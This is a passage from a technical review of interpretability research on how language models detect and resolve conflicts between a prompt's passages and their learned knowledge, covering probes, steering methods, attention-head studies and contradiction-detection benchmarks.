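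They compared it with Context-Aware Steering (CAS), which strengthens the model's reliance on the whole context without favouring any passage. For the three types with a correct answer, the score is the percentage of correct answers. For the others, it measures how unequally the response draws on the passages, from 0 (equal use) to 100 (complete reliance on one). A response that took 69% from one passage and 31% from another would score 38.

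| Type and score | Llama-3.1-8B: no steering | CAS | Towards centre | GPT-OSS-20B: no steering | CAS | Towards centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential, accuracy | 24.8 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 42.1 | 45.7 |
| Misinformation, accuracy | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
| Temporal, accuracy | 19.5 | 34.7 | 38.7 | 63.2 | 65.5 | 64.1 |
| Ambiguity, inequality | 41.5 | 35.7 | 30.8 | 39.8 | 33.4 | 28.8 |
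| Granularity, inequality | 34.4 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 21.8 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Perspective, inequality | 36.9 | 33.5 | 27.7 | 34.5 | 31.3 | 32.0 |

Steering towards the centre improved every score in Llama. In GPT-OSS-20B, it improved every score except granularity, where the responses became slightly less balanced. The effect on Llama's summaries is consistent with the vector counteracting the pull towards the first passage.

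The gains in accuracy are harder to attribute to position. In Llama, CAS, which treats the context as a single block, achieved 54 to 79% of the same gains, so much of the improvement may come from the model relying more on the context in general. Steering along random directions of the same length would show how much of the improvement depends on the chosen direction.

The misinformation results raise a further doubt, because using the passages more evenly should help only if the first one tends to be wrong. In the sample that Yang and colleagues print, the first passage is true and the other two are false, so a model that weighted all three equally would lean towards the wrong answer. If the steering works by weakening the first passage's influence, accuracy should rise when that passage is false and fall when it is true, which they could check by splitting the misinformation results.

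## Text that contradicts what the model has learned

To contradict what a model has learned, a researcher first has to find out what it learned, usually by asking a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?" without any supporting text. If the model answers "Madrid", the researcher asks the same question again after a passage that supports another answer. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses a very short version of this test. A model that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" then gets a prompt stating that Paris is the capital of Italy. The answer "Italy" counts as following the prompt, "France" as following what the model learned, and anything else as neither.

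Many studies instead use ready-made pairs of passages. In NQ-Swap, which Longpre and colleagues published in 2021, each pair consists of a passage that answers a question and a copy in which the answer is replaced with another name of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. The dataset has 4,746 pairs. Its labels are correct only if the model has learned the original answer.

### From detecting the conflict to choosing a source

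In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues published what seems to be the first layer-by-layer account of conflicts between a prompt and what the model has learned. They trained probes to distinguish two prompts containing the same question, one with a passage that agreed with what the model had learned and one with a passage that contradicted it. They trained each probe 20 times with different random seeds, and no question appeared in both the training and test sets.

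In Llama3-8B, the accuracy of the hidden-state probes peaked at about 90% at layer 14 of 32 and declined only slightly afterward. Probes on the outputs of the attention blocks and the MLPs followed the same trend up to layer 14, but were much less accurate than the hidden-state probes in later layers. This suggests that the later blocks add little new information about the conflict, while the residual stream retains what earlier blocks added. Llama2-7B, which also has 32 layers, peaked at layers 13 to 14 on NQ-Swap, Macnoise and ConflictQA.

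A second set of probes predicted which source the model would follow. For these, Zhao and colleagues kept only the prompts with a contradicting passage and sorted them by the model's answer. The probes improved gradually from the first layer and did best at layer 16 or 17 of 32, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers infer that the model chooses a source after it has detected the conflict.

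The order of the peaks is consistent with that explanation, but they are only two or three layers apart, and a peak shows where information is easiest to read, which may not be where the model selects a source. The two groups also contain different questions, so if a model answers from memory mainly for well-known subjects, a probe could predict the source from the subject alone, before the model has selected one.

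The hidden states also had a different distribution of values depending on the source. Zhao and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, the Gini index and the Hoyer measure. They call the property skewness, but all three are high when a few numbers in the vector are much larger than the rest. The Hoyer measure shows how this works. For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ numbers,

$$\text{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert h\rVert_1 / \lVert h\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

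where $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert h\rVert_2$ is the vector's ordinary length. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0 and (2, 0, 0, 0) scores 1, although both have length 2.

From layer 20 to layer 30 of 32, the hidden states in Llama3-8B were more concentrated when the model answered from the passage than when it answered from memory. In Llama2-7B the difference began at layer 17. The outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs did not show this pattern.

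Neither $\lVert h\rVert_1$ nor $\lVert h\rVert_2$ differed significantly between the groups, even though the Hoyer measure depends only on their ratio. This can happen if the norms vary a lot from prompt to prompt while their ratio varies little. It isn't clear what the concentration means. By layer 20, Llama has already begun to form an answer, so the difference could reflect the model's confidence or which questions ended up in each group.

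### A clash with memory or an odd passage

A model can detect that a swapped name doesn't fit a passage even if it couldn't have answered the question. For example, a passage might describe a city with the Prado museum and a Spanish royal palace but call it Lisbon. A probe could score highly by detecting such misfits, whether or not the model had retrieved "Madrid" as the answer.

The results on ConflictQA help a little because its passages don't depend on a swapped name. A language model wrote them to argue for an answer. But *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) reports that in one part of ConflictQA, the contradicting passages average 82 words and the agreeing ones 51, so a probe could use length to tell them apart.

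A direct test would include questions that the model can't answer from memory. With $s$ for the probe's average score, the part that depends on memory is

$$\big(s_{\text{known, swapped}} - s_{\text{known, original}}\big) - \big(s_{\text{unknown, swapped}} - s_{\text{unknown, original}}\big)$$

If swapping the name raised the score from 0.15 to 0.85 on known questions and from 0.25 to 0.75 on unknown ones, only 0.20 of the 0.70 rise would depend on knowing the answer. Zhao and colleagues don't report this comparison.

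*Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio, 2026) repeated the original experiment with Llama-3-8B and NQ-Swap. The probes reached about 80% accuracy at layer 13 of 32, which is a similar depth to the original result but a lower accuracy. Because the replication used the same passages, it can't show whether the probes detect a contradiction with what the model has learned or just an odd name in the passage.

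In their next experiment, Laraspata and colleagues showed Llama questions followed by another model's answers, and tested whether the conflict probes flagged the wrong ones. If the probes detect conflicts with what Llama has learned, they should flag a wrong answer when Llama knows the right one. The researchers conclude that knowledge conflicts can't fully explain the activation patterns of such errors. This is weak evidence against the probes, because a wrong answer doesn't conflict with Llama's knowledge if it never learned the right one, and the prompts also had a different format. One of the test sets, Mu-SHROOM, contains only wrong answers, so a probe that labeled every answer a conflict would score 100% on it.

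Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, ran a similar transfer test with stricter controls. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Yen had it write short biographies of well-known people, changed a year in each, and asked it to split the altered biographies into separate claims while correcting anything it knew to be wrong. Of the 170 claims that contained the year, 108 restored the original and 62 copied the altered one. (With a neutral instruction, only 4 of 186 restored it.)

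Yen then applied a probe trained on NQ-Swap to the last token of each claim. It separated restored from copied years with an AUC of 0.98 at layer 28 of 28, 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.91 at layer 19. The 0.98 is limited evidence that both situations share a representation, because the two groups of claims differ so much that many arbitrary directions separate them. At layer 28, the middle 95% of random directions had AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91, and a probe trained directly on the two groups scored 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer.

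After correction for testing 21 layers, the NQ-Swap probe beat random directions only at layer 28, and only for two of the three ways Yen drew those directions.

Even a clear win would have been hard to interpret, because the altered biography contradicts the model's memory in both groups. The groups differ in how the model responded to the contradiction. Yen therefore used biographies without an altered year to check whether the probe merely separates recalling from copying. On these, the probe reached only 0.665 at layer 28, which is evidence against that explanation, although the two comparisons involve different kinds of claims.

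The 90% result in Llama still holds despite the random-direction result. Zhao and colleagues tested their probes on the same kind of passages they had trained on, and both groups contained the same questions, so there were fewer large differences for an arbitrary direction to pick up. But the random-direction result does mean that a high AUC on a new kind of conflict is weak evidence that a probe has found a general conflict signal.

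Yen also found an error in the study's earlier procedure that other researchers could easily repeat. NQ-Swap's passages come in pairs, and a random split often puts one passage of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. Memorising the first then misleads the probe about the second. At layer 8 of 28, this lowered accuracy to 24%, compared with 56% when both passages of each pair were kept in the same set.

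With the correct split, the best accuracy on NQ-Swap was about 88%, at or near layer 20 of 28. If accuracy had peaked at the same relative depth as in Llama, the best layer would have been around 12. Layer 20 fits better with the idea that accuracy peaks shortly before the model starts to form its answer, though two models aren't enough to establish a rule.

### How a passage rotates the truth direction

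Another way to study the effect of a contradicting passage is to ask whether it changes how the model represents the truth of a statement. Adarsh and colleagues gave each model a statement in four prompts. Two told the model to support the statement and two told it to refute it, in each case once with a passage and once without. For each statement and layer, they subtracted the hidden state of the false answer from that of the true one at the final prompt token. This gives one vector without context, $v_{\text{nc}}$, and one with context, $v_{\text{c}}$. The angle between them is

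$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{\text{c}}\cdot v_{\text{nc}}}{\lVert v_{\text{c}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{nc}}\rVert}\right)$$

They also computed the relative magnitude, $\lVert v_{\text{c}}\rVert^2 / \lVert v_{\text{nc}}\rVert^2$, which is above 1 when the passage pushes the true and false answers further apart. If $v_{\text{nc}}$ is (4, 0) and $v_{\text{c}}$ is (3, 3), the angle between them is 45 degrees and the relative magnitude is 18/16, or 1.13.

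In all four models, the average angle across statements was close to 90 degrees in the early layers, fell sharply to a minimum, and then either stayed level or rose again.

| Model | Angle begins to fall | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about layer 9 of 32 | about layer 15 of 32 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | about layer 9 of 40 | about layer 15 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | layers 14–16 of 36 | layers 20–25 of 36 |
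| SmolLM3-3B | layers 14–16 of 36 | layers 20–25 of 36 |

Adarsh and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the two larger models reach the second phase sooner. Model family could also explain it. Qwen2.5-7B is nearly as large as Llama-3.1-8B, yet it also changes later in the network by several other measures. Testing small and large models from the same family would help separate the two explanations.

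In the third phase, the angle stayed roughly level for most datasets, but in Llama, Mistral and Qwen it rose again for passages from the contradicting half of ConflictQA and for a set of political fact-checks. The angle was consistently larger for contradicting passages than for agreeing ones. The researchers suggest that an agreeing passage and the model's memory support the same direction, while a contradicting passage leaves two competing signals in the later layers.

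They also replaced each passage with five kinds of irrelevant text: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages that belonged to other statements. The table shows how much further the real passage rotated the vector at the last layer than the irrelevant text did, as a range over the five kinds.

| Model | Contradicting passage | Agreeing passage |
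|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0° to 22.4° | −10.3° to 2.5° |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5° to 16.7° | 0.1° to 4.9° |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8° to 8.5° | −9.1° to −1.5° |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0° to 4.9° | −3.1° to 1.7° |

A contradicting passage might rotate the vector just because the passage is odd. When attached to the wrong statement, it is equally odd but has nothing to do with the statement. The matching passage rotated the vector further than the mismatched one by 13.0 degrees in Llama and 12.5 degrees in Mistral. The difference was only 2.0 degrees in SmolLM and absent in Qwen. Length can't explain the results for the other four versions, because the researchers gave the irrelevant text as many words as the real passage.

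The passages may not contradict what these particular models have learned, though. ConflictQA was built around what other, larger models had learned, and Adarsh and colleagues acknowledge that their models may lack that knowledge. They also kept only statements for which the model followed its instructions in all four prompts. Llama followed its instructions with only 51% of contradicting passages and 41% of agreeing ones, so the two averages may cover rather different statements.

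A more basic problem is that the angle doesn't depend on which answers are true. The vector is the supporting state minus the refuting state for "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and the refuting state minus the supporting state for "Barcelona is the capital of Spain". Mislabelling a statement would therefore reverse both $v_{\text{c}}$ and $v_{\text{nc}}$, which would change neither the angle between them nor the relative magnitude.

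So the angle measures how a passage changes the difference between being told to answer "Yes" and being told to answer "No". The drop in the middle layers may mainly show that the instructed answer has reached the final prompt token in much the same form with or without a passage. A contradicting passage disturbs this difference more than an agreeing one does, which is still informative but doesn't establish that the passage rotates a general truth direction.

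Averaging the vectors over many statements before measuring the angle between the two averages would make the result depend on the labels. Adarsh and colleagues computed averaged directions for another purpose, and steering along them switched nearly every answer in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM. A natural next step would therefore be to compare these directions with and without a passage.

### Two memories that clash

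Sometimes the model has learned both contradictory claims in training. Such conflicts are hard to study in ordinary training data because nobody knows exactly which facts the model saw or how often. Pham and colleagues therefore created conflicts through training, using their biographies of invented people. They had GPT-4o invent names for 2,000 people and kept only names that didn't occur in OpenWebText, which stands in for GPT-2's training data. The universities' names were made of random letters, and each began with a different token so that the first token of an answer identifies it.

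The conflicting biographies changed either the university or the employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attends the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The researchers trained GPT2-XL for 40 passes over the full set. They then gave this model and the conflict-free control the start of a biography, up to "University of", and used the logit lens to measure the entropy of the next-word probabilities at each layer.

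After layer 40 of 48, this uncertainty kept falling towards 0 in the control but rose towards 1 in the model with conflicting memories. (The study doesn't state the base of the logarithm in its entropy. If it is 2, an even split between two universities would give a value of 1.) Pham and colleagues conclude that the model settles on one answer early and encounters the competing memory only in the final layers.

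The researchers found a similar pattern in three other models. To test which layers matter, they replaced a single layer's attention output with the control model's and counted how often the answer flipped to the other university or employer. They also trained conflicts about real facts into the models, using DynamicQA, a dataset that includes disputed facts and facts that change over time.

| Model | Most effective layer | Flips, invented people | Flips, real facts |
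|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 44 of 48 (46 for real facts) | 21.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 of 16 | 61.9% | 42.5% |
| OPT-2.7B | 28 of 32 | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35 of 36 (33 for real facts) | 58.6% | 27.4% |

The most effective layer is always near the end, across all four model families. This agrees with the uncertainty measure but doesn't rely on the logit lens. For the two models retested, a second control, exposed to the universities and employers as often as the conflicting model was, gave nearly the same results, so the flips don't simply reflect how often each name appeared.

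Real facts are harder to flip, probably because the original training data already mentioned them in many ways. Pham and colleagues looked at the heads that contributed most to each answer and discarded those that supported both, leaving only specialised heads that favour one answer. In OPT-2.7B, an average of 13.9 specialised heads remained for each invented conflict but only 7.1 for each real one, so interventions have fewer heads to act on when the fact is real.

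They also searched for a set of heads that handles conflicts in general, by patching only heads that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the cases. With invented people, this flipped 5% of answers in GPT2-XL, 33% in OPT-2.7B, 47% in Llama-3.2-1B and 52% in Qwen3-4B. The researchers call these rates modest and suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts, with the stronger one deciding the answer. This explanation fits GPT2-XL, where only five heads met the criterion. In Llama and Qwen, patching around 25 shared heads flipped about half the answers, so different cases may share some machinery, though these heads may only retrieve universities and employers and have no special role in conflicts.

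### Why the signal comes so much later

Part of the delay probably occurs because the layers have to retrieve both of Niels Cavalli's universities from the weights. In GPT2-XL, the blocks that add most to the two candidates lie between layers 21 and 47 of 48.

The methods also differ. Unlike a probe, the uncertainty measure detects a conflict only when the conflict changes the scores of words. If someone measured uncertainty on conflicts between a passage and the model's memory, the signal might appear after layer 14 of 32, as the difference in distribution does.

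An even spread over all 25 universities would give 4.6 bits of uncertainty whether the model had learned one biography or two, so uncertainty could miss a conflict while many candidates remain. But uncertainty in the conflicting model rises again after layer 40, so by then the logit lens must have concentrated probability on fewer words than it did at the end. This early low uncertainty doesn't show that the most probable word was one of the right universities, because a logit lens can give high probability to a word that later layers discard.

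A probe would help settle how much the method matters. It could be trained at each layer of the same GPT2-XL to distinguish people with two conflicting biographies from people with one. If it succeeded at layer 20 of 48, the conflict would be readable many layers before it disturbs the prediction. Each single biography would need to appear in training as often as a conflicting pair combined, since otherwise the probe could succeed by detecting how familiar a name is.

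The training procedure might also contribute. Pham and colleagues added both the invented and the real conflicts in a late round of training. If facts learned this way depend more on the final layers than facts from the original training do, conflicts learned earlier could appear at a different depth. They didn't test such conflicts.

### Models that also see pictures

In a model that accepts images, an image can also contradict the model's memory or the text. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built examples in which an image contradicts memory or the text, or the text contradicts memory. They had three models reason at length about each example, and used a language model to mark where the written reasoning relied on incompatible facts. They then tested whether linear probes could identify the conflict from the hidden states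 at those tokens.

In two 7B models from the Qwen2.5 family, the probes did best between layers 15 and 22 of 28, peaking at layer 20. That matches the depth at which Yen's probe did well on NQ-Swap in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, even though these measurements come from the model's reasoning rather than the final prompt token. In Llama-3.2V-11B, the signal stayed strong as late as layer 39 of 40, so it does not always peak shortly before the answer forms.

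The probes' AUCs were 93 to 99%, but these figures use only the highest-scoring token in each stretch that the annotator had marked. When scored on every token, a probe missed 47% of the conflict tokens. The probes also identified every example of text contradicting memory in two of the models, but they could have done so by recognising the type of task without representing the conflict, because only the other examples depend on visual evidence. Tang and colleagues would need consistent examples of each type, with the same mix of pictures and text, to rule that out.

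## Why a model can register a contradiction and still fail to act on it

A linear probe can usually detect whether a passage contradicts what Llama3-8B has learned, yet language models often miss contradictions when someone asks about them directly. The later layers might not use what the probe detects, or they might use it but weight something else more. The probe and the question might also measure different things. A model may also miss a contradiction because it never computes that the two claims conflict.

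### How often models notice a contradiction

Two tests from 2025 give widely varying rates, all for models that are no longer the most capable available.

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (June 2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues gave ten models lists of contradictory relations between points on an invented map, such as one point lying 5 units east and 2 units north of another. They asked each model how two of the points were related and told it to answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information was contradictory. The last column of the table comes from a separate test with consistent lists.

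| Model | Contradictions flagged | East-west errors on consistent lists |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 91.3% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 31.1% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 21.8% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 12.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 76.2% |

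The models that flagged the most contradictions also made the fewest errors when there was no contradiction. GPT-4o got most east-west relations wrong even on consistent lists, so it probably missed the contradictions because it couldn't determine where the points were. If so, it never computed the conflict, and a probe might not have found one either.

The percentages warrant some caution. Lin and colleagues report this score only for contradictory lists, so a model that always answered "INCONSISTENT" would score 100%. They used 380 samples, which is the number of ordered pairs among 20 points, so all the questions may concern a single contradictory map.

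Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran tested a setting closer to ordinary use in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (April 2025). They had Claude 3 Sonnet write contradictions into sets of documents from a question-answering dataset. Some contradictions were within one document, some were between two, and some, which they call conditional, were between two documents that conflict only in light of a third. For example, one document says that a family spends every winter in the tropics, another says that they ski every winter, and a third says that they take one holiday a year. They asked four models whether the documents contained conflicting information, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

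The models detected between 0.6% and 45.6% of contradictions within one document, depending on the model and the instruction. They detected at most 89.3% of contradictions between two documents. In six of the eight combinations of model and instruction, at least 90% of the sets that the model flagged contained a contradiction. But the best combination found only 57% of all contradictions.

The difference between one document and two is surprising, because the researchers generated both types in much the same way, by writing a statement that reverses an existing one and continuing it for a paragraph. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference, since a model asked whether "the documents contain conflicting information" could reasonably look for documents that disagree with each other. Some of the test items are also doubtful. Two expert annotators, who saw only items with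 an intended contradiction, found a contradiction in 84 of 100 items of the first two types and in 17 of 40 conditional ones. In one conditional example printed in the paper, the first two documents are identical.

### Sixteen models and the answer "True"

A more recent test seems to show a complete failure. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen open-weight models chains of rules about made-up words: if A then B, if B then C, and so on up to F. The prompt stated that A is true and C is false, which is a contradiction because A and the first two rules imply C. The models had to say whether F is true by answering "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate" counted as correct.

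All five small instruction-tuned models scored zero, as did Gemma 3 27B. Mistral Small 24B was right in one of 320 trials. The nine reasoning models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer, scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was among the best, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size, scored zero. The effect of the contradiction's position in the prompt varied by model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B detected the contradiction in 90% of trials when it came last and 55% when it came first. The rates for gpt-oss-20b were 70% and 75%.

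The zero scores on contradictions are limited evidence of how the models handled the rules. In the other two parts of the benchmark, which have long chains or irrelevant rules but no contradiction, the right answer is always "True". A program that always printed "True" would score 100% on both parts and zero on the contradictions, and several instruction-tuned models got the same scores. These models may have followed the rules, but the benchmark can't show this without consistent chains whose answer is "False" or "Indeterminate".

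The prompt also doesn't specify what to answer when the rules conflict, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. "True" is even defensible, because in classical logic every statement follows from contradictory premises. Gpt-oss-20b gives better evidence, because it answered "True" in all the trials with irrelevant rules but "Indeterminate" in 72.5% of those with a contradiction, which shows that the contradiction changed its answer.

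Writing out the reasoning could help because it puts intermediate results into the text. Once a model has written that C must be true, the conflict with "C is false" is between two explicit sentences, which is easier to detect than a conflict the layers have to derive. But it doesn't always help. In Gokul and colleagues' test, telling models to think step by step raised Claude 3 Sonnet's detection rate from 30% to 57% and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's from 54% to 20%. Lin and colleagues' prompts asked every model, including GPT-4o, for a step-by-step analysis.

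Islam and colleagues tested no frontier models, so we can't tell from their results or the 2025 figures how often the best current systems miss these kinds of contradictions.

### Competition between the prompt and memory

Unlike these tests, experiments on context-memory conflicts can show what happens inside a model when it misses a conflict, because each prompt has two candidate answers whose scores researchers can follow through the layers.

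Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", all about facts that the model completed correctly without the false statement. They applied the logit lens to the output of every attention block, MLP and attention head at the final prompt token, and computed

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{Google}) - \ell(\text{Apple})$$

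where $\ell$ is the amount that the component adds to a word's score. A positive $\Delta$ means that the component favours the prompt over memory.

In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers (numbered from 0), "Google" ended up ahead of "Apple" in 96% of the prompts. Its lead appeared after about the fifth layer and then grew, mostly through the attention blocks. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 reduced this lead the most, supplying about 70% of all the negative $\Delta$ in the network.

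These two heads attend mainly to "Google" in the prompt and lower its score, rather than retrieving "Apple" from memory. Ortu and colleagues found that "Apple" normally came out ahead in 4.1% of prompts. Disabling both heads lowered that share to 0.7%, while multiplying their attention to "Google" by 5 raised it to 50%. The multiplication changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention values. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%.

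So whether the model favors the prompt or its memory depends on the relative strength of a few contributions, and a small change can reverse the outcome. The researchers chose the best of four multipliers and compared only the two words, so "Apple" could score higher than the other word without being the model's actual answer.

It's less clear whether the two heads respond to a contradiction at all. Ortu and colleagues cite McDougall and colleagues (2023), who found that the same heads suppress copying in GPT-2 small. The heads may lower the score of "Google" simply because the word has already appeared. The prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by" would test this. If the heads lower "Apple" just as much, they are reacting to repetition.

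The word "Redefine" is also more or less an instruction to accept the new statement. Answering "Google" is therefore sensible, and I wouldn't count the 96% as failures to act on a contradiction.

### Removing the heads on one side

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) used more neutral prompts, such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They first disabled blocks in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. The early MLPs mattered for the words of the prompt, and the middle and late attention blocks mattered for the final prompt token. The attention blocks' outputs began to favour the eventual answer mainly from layer 24 of 48.

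They then blocked the final token's attention to particular words, nine layers at a time. The final token depended first on "capital of", then on "France" in the question. In later layers, among prompts that the model answered from memory, blocking attention to "Rome" in the false statement made "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to "France" in the same statement made "Paris" less likely. The false statement therefore also helps the model retrieve the memory it contradicts, because it names the country.

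To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues replaced "Rome" with a placeholder for an unknown word, recorded each head's output, and inserted that output into the original run while keeping all other heads fixed. The effect on the gap between the two answers measures how much the head favours one over the other. Memory heads favour "Paris" and context heads favour "Rome". To steer the model towards one answer, the researchers then disabled the heads that favoured the other.

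| Model | Answers from memory, before and after | Answers from the prompt, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2%, 97.9% | 40.8%, 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5%, 93.3% | 62.5%, 99.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3%, 98.1% | 53.7%, 97.4% |

In most cases, then, the losing answer was available, and the model gave it once the heads favoring the other answer were disabled. In the most striking example, GPT-3.5 rewrote the false statements as short documents, and LLaMA2-7B followed them only 4.0% of the time. Disabling the heads that Jin and colleagues had identified with the one-sentence version raised this to 73.4%, so the model had processed the documents well enough to use their answers.

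Disabling attention heads selected using facts about capitals also made models answer from memory more often on other kinds of facts, though the effect varied. With the heads disabled, LLaMA2-7B answered 90.5% of questions about continents from memory, up from 30.9%, while GPT-2 XL rose only from 41.5% to 53.1%.

A model can promote two conflicting answers without comparing them. One attention head can raise the score of "Paris" while another raises the score of "Rome", even if nothing in the network represents that a country has only one capital. A probe trained on such prompts might detect that two answers are competing, which is useful for a warning system but doesn't show that the model has recognised a contradiction.

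Jin and colleagues also tried prompts with two statements, one that agreed with the model's memory and one that contradicted it. GPT-2 XL gave the memorized answer 97.6% of the time, but it now seemed to copy the answer from the agreeing statement instead of retrieving it from memory. They infer that the attention blocks contain a mechanism for choosing between internal and external knowledge. But the agreeing statement comes first in their template, and other models tend to favor the first of several passages regardless of content. Reversing the order would show how much of the 97.6% depends on memory.

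### Heads that serve both sides

The division into memory heads and context heads may not hold in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced Ortu and colleagues' main results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, but found that heads were much less specialised in Llama 3.1 8B.

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li et al., 2025), which introduced the JUICE method, argues that contributions from the prompt and from memory are superposed, so that one head can carry both. This would explain the paper's finding that heads switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of "Rome", the answer in the prompt, and 2 to the score of "Paris", the answer in memory. Its net effect favours the prompt, so a researcher would label it a context head. If a small change of wording reverses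 these numbers, the head favours memory, and disabling it would have the opposite effect on the answer.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Li and colleagues found that the effects of several interventions don't necessarily add up, so researchers can't predict the effect of a combined intervention by summing the effects of single ones. They also found that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either its memory or the context.

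Jin and colleagues' results in LLaMA2-7B are compatible with this, because they selected heads by net effect. Disabling enough heads that favor the same answer on balance can decide the output, even if each head also adds some support for the other answer. The selection would fail only if the net effects changed sign on new prompts. That may have happened to some extent in GPT-2 XL on prompts about continents, though the smaller gain there could also be due to a weaker memory for continents.

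### Changing the source with sparse autoencoder features

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, who trained the conflict probes on Llama3-8B, also tested whether they could change which source the model follows. Their 2024 paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, introduces SpARE, a method that edits hidden states with features from a sparse autoencoder. This should disturb less unrelated information than adding one average vector.

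They took prompts whose passage contradicts the model's memory and divided them by whether the model answered from the passage or from memory. They then measured how much information each feature at the final prompt token carries about which source the model used, and kept the most informative features. In Gemma 2 9B, these were fewer than 0.05% of the features in the six layers they edited. They labeled each selected feature a passage feature or a memory feature, depending on which group of prompts activated it more on average.

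To steer a model towards memory, SpARE reduces the passage features and increases the memory features. With $z_i$ for a feature's current activation, $c_i$ for the average activation of a passage feature in prompts that the model answered from the passage, and $m_i$ for the average activation of a memory feature in prompts that it answered from memory, the amounts removed and added are

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i, c_i), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(m_i - z_i, 0)$$

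(For every other feature, $c_i$ or $m_i$ is zero, so its activation stays unchanged.) If $f_i$ is the feature's vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i (z_i^+ - z_i^-)\, f_i$$

For example, if a passage feature has an activation of 2 and an average of 3, steering towards memory lowers its activation by 2. If a memory feature has an activation of 1 and an average of 4, the same steering raises its activation by 3. Steering towards the passage lowers the memory features and raises the passage features instead.

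The table shows how often the models' answers exactly matched the remembered answer or the passage's answer on NQ-Swap. The first number in each pair is without steering and the second is with steering towards that answer.

| Model | Layers edited | Remembered answer | Passage's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 13–16 of 32 | 26.6%, 47.5% | 42.7%, 77.7% |
| Llama2-7B | 12–15 of 32 | 22.2%, 43.8% | 41.7%, 69.3% |
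| Gemma 2 9B | 23–25 and 29–31 of 42 | 26.3%, 44.1% | 46.0%, 73.8% |

These are net changes over all questions, so some of the gain may come from questions that the model would otherwise have answered with neither candidate. For Llama3-8B, that was about 31% of questions. When Zhao and colleagues counted only answers that switched from one source to the other, every method they tried was less effective at moving models from the passage to memory than from memory to the passage. The choice of features seems to matter, since directly adding and subtracting the average hidden states raised Llama3-8B's remembered answers to only 37.9%.

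SpARE needs to both add and remove features. Only adding them gave worse results than no steering, and only removing them cut accuracy to zero for both answers. The researchers take the drop to zero as evidence that the removed features had carried the original choice, but damage to the model's general ability to answer would give the same result.

### What steering does to the conflict probe

Steering also changes how well the probes detect conflict. Zhao and colleagues edited layer 15 of 32 in Llama3-8B and applied the probes again. Steering towards memory immediately made the probes worse at telling conflicting from agreeing passages, while steering towards the passage made them better.

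They conclude that steering weakens or strengthens the conflict signal, but the probe may have partly been detecting which answer the model was preparing. When the passage agrees with the model's memory, both give the same answer, so the model should usually be preparing the remembered one. Steering any prompt towards the remembered answer could therefore make its hidden state resemble those of prompts with agreeing passages, even if the model still represents the conflict. One could check this without steering, by testing the probe on conflicting prompts that the model already answers from memory. A probe that detects conflict should flag these as often as other conflicting prompts.

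In the earlier comparison, Llama's hidden states were more concentrated when it followed the passage, but the two groups contained different questions. In this experiment the prompts were the same, and steering towards the passage still made the hidden states more concentrated from layer 19 onwards, while steering towards memory made them less concentrated. The concentration therefore seems to result from which source the model follows, and not just from the questions.

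### Unused, outweighed or a different measurement

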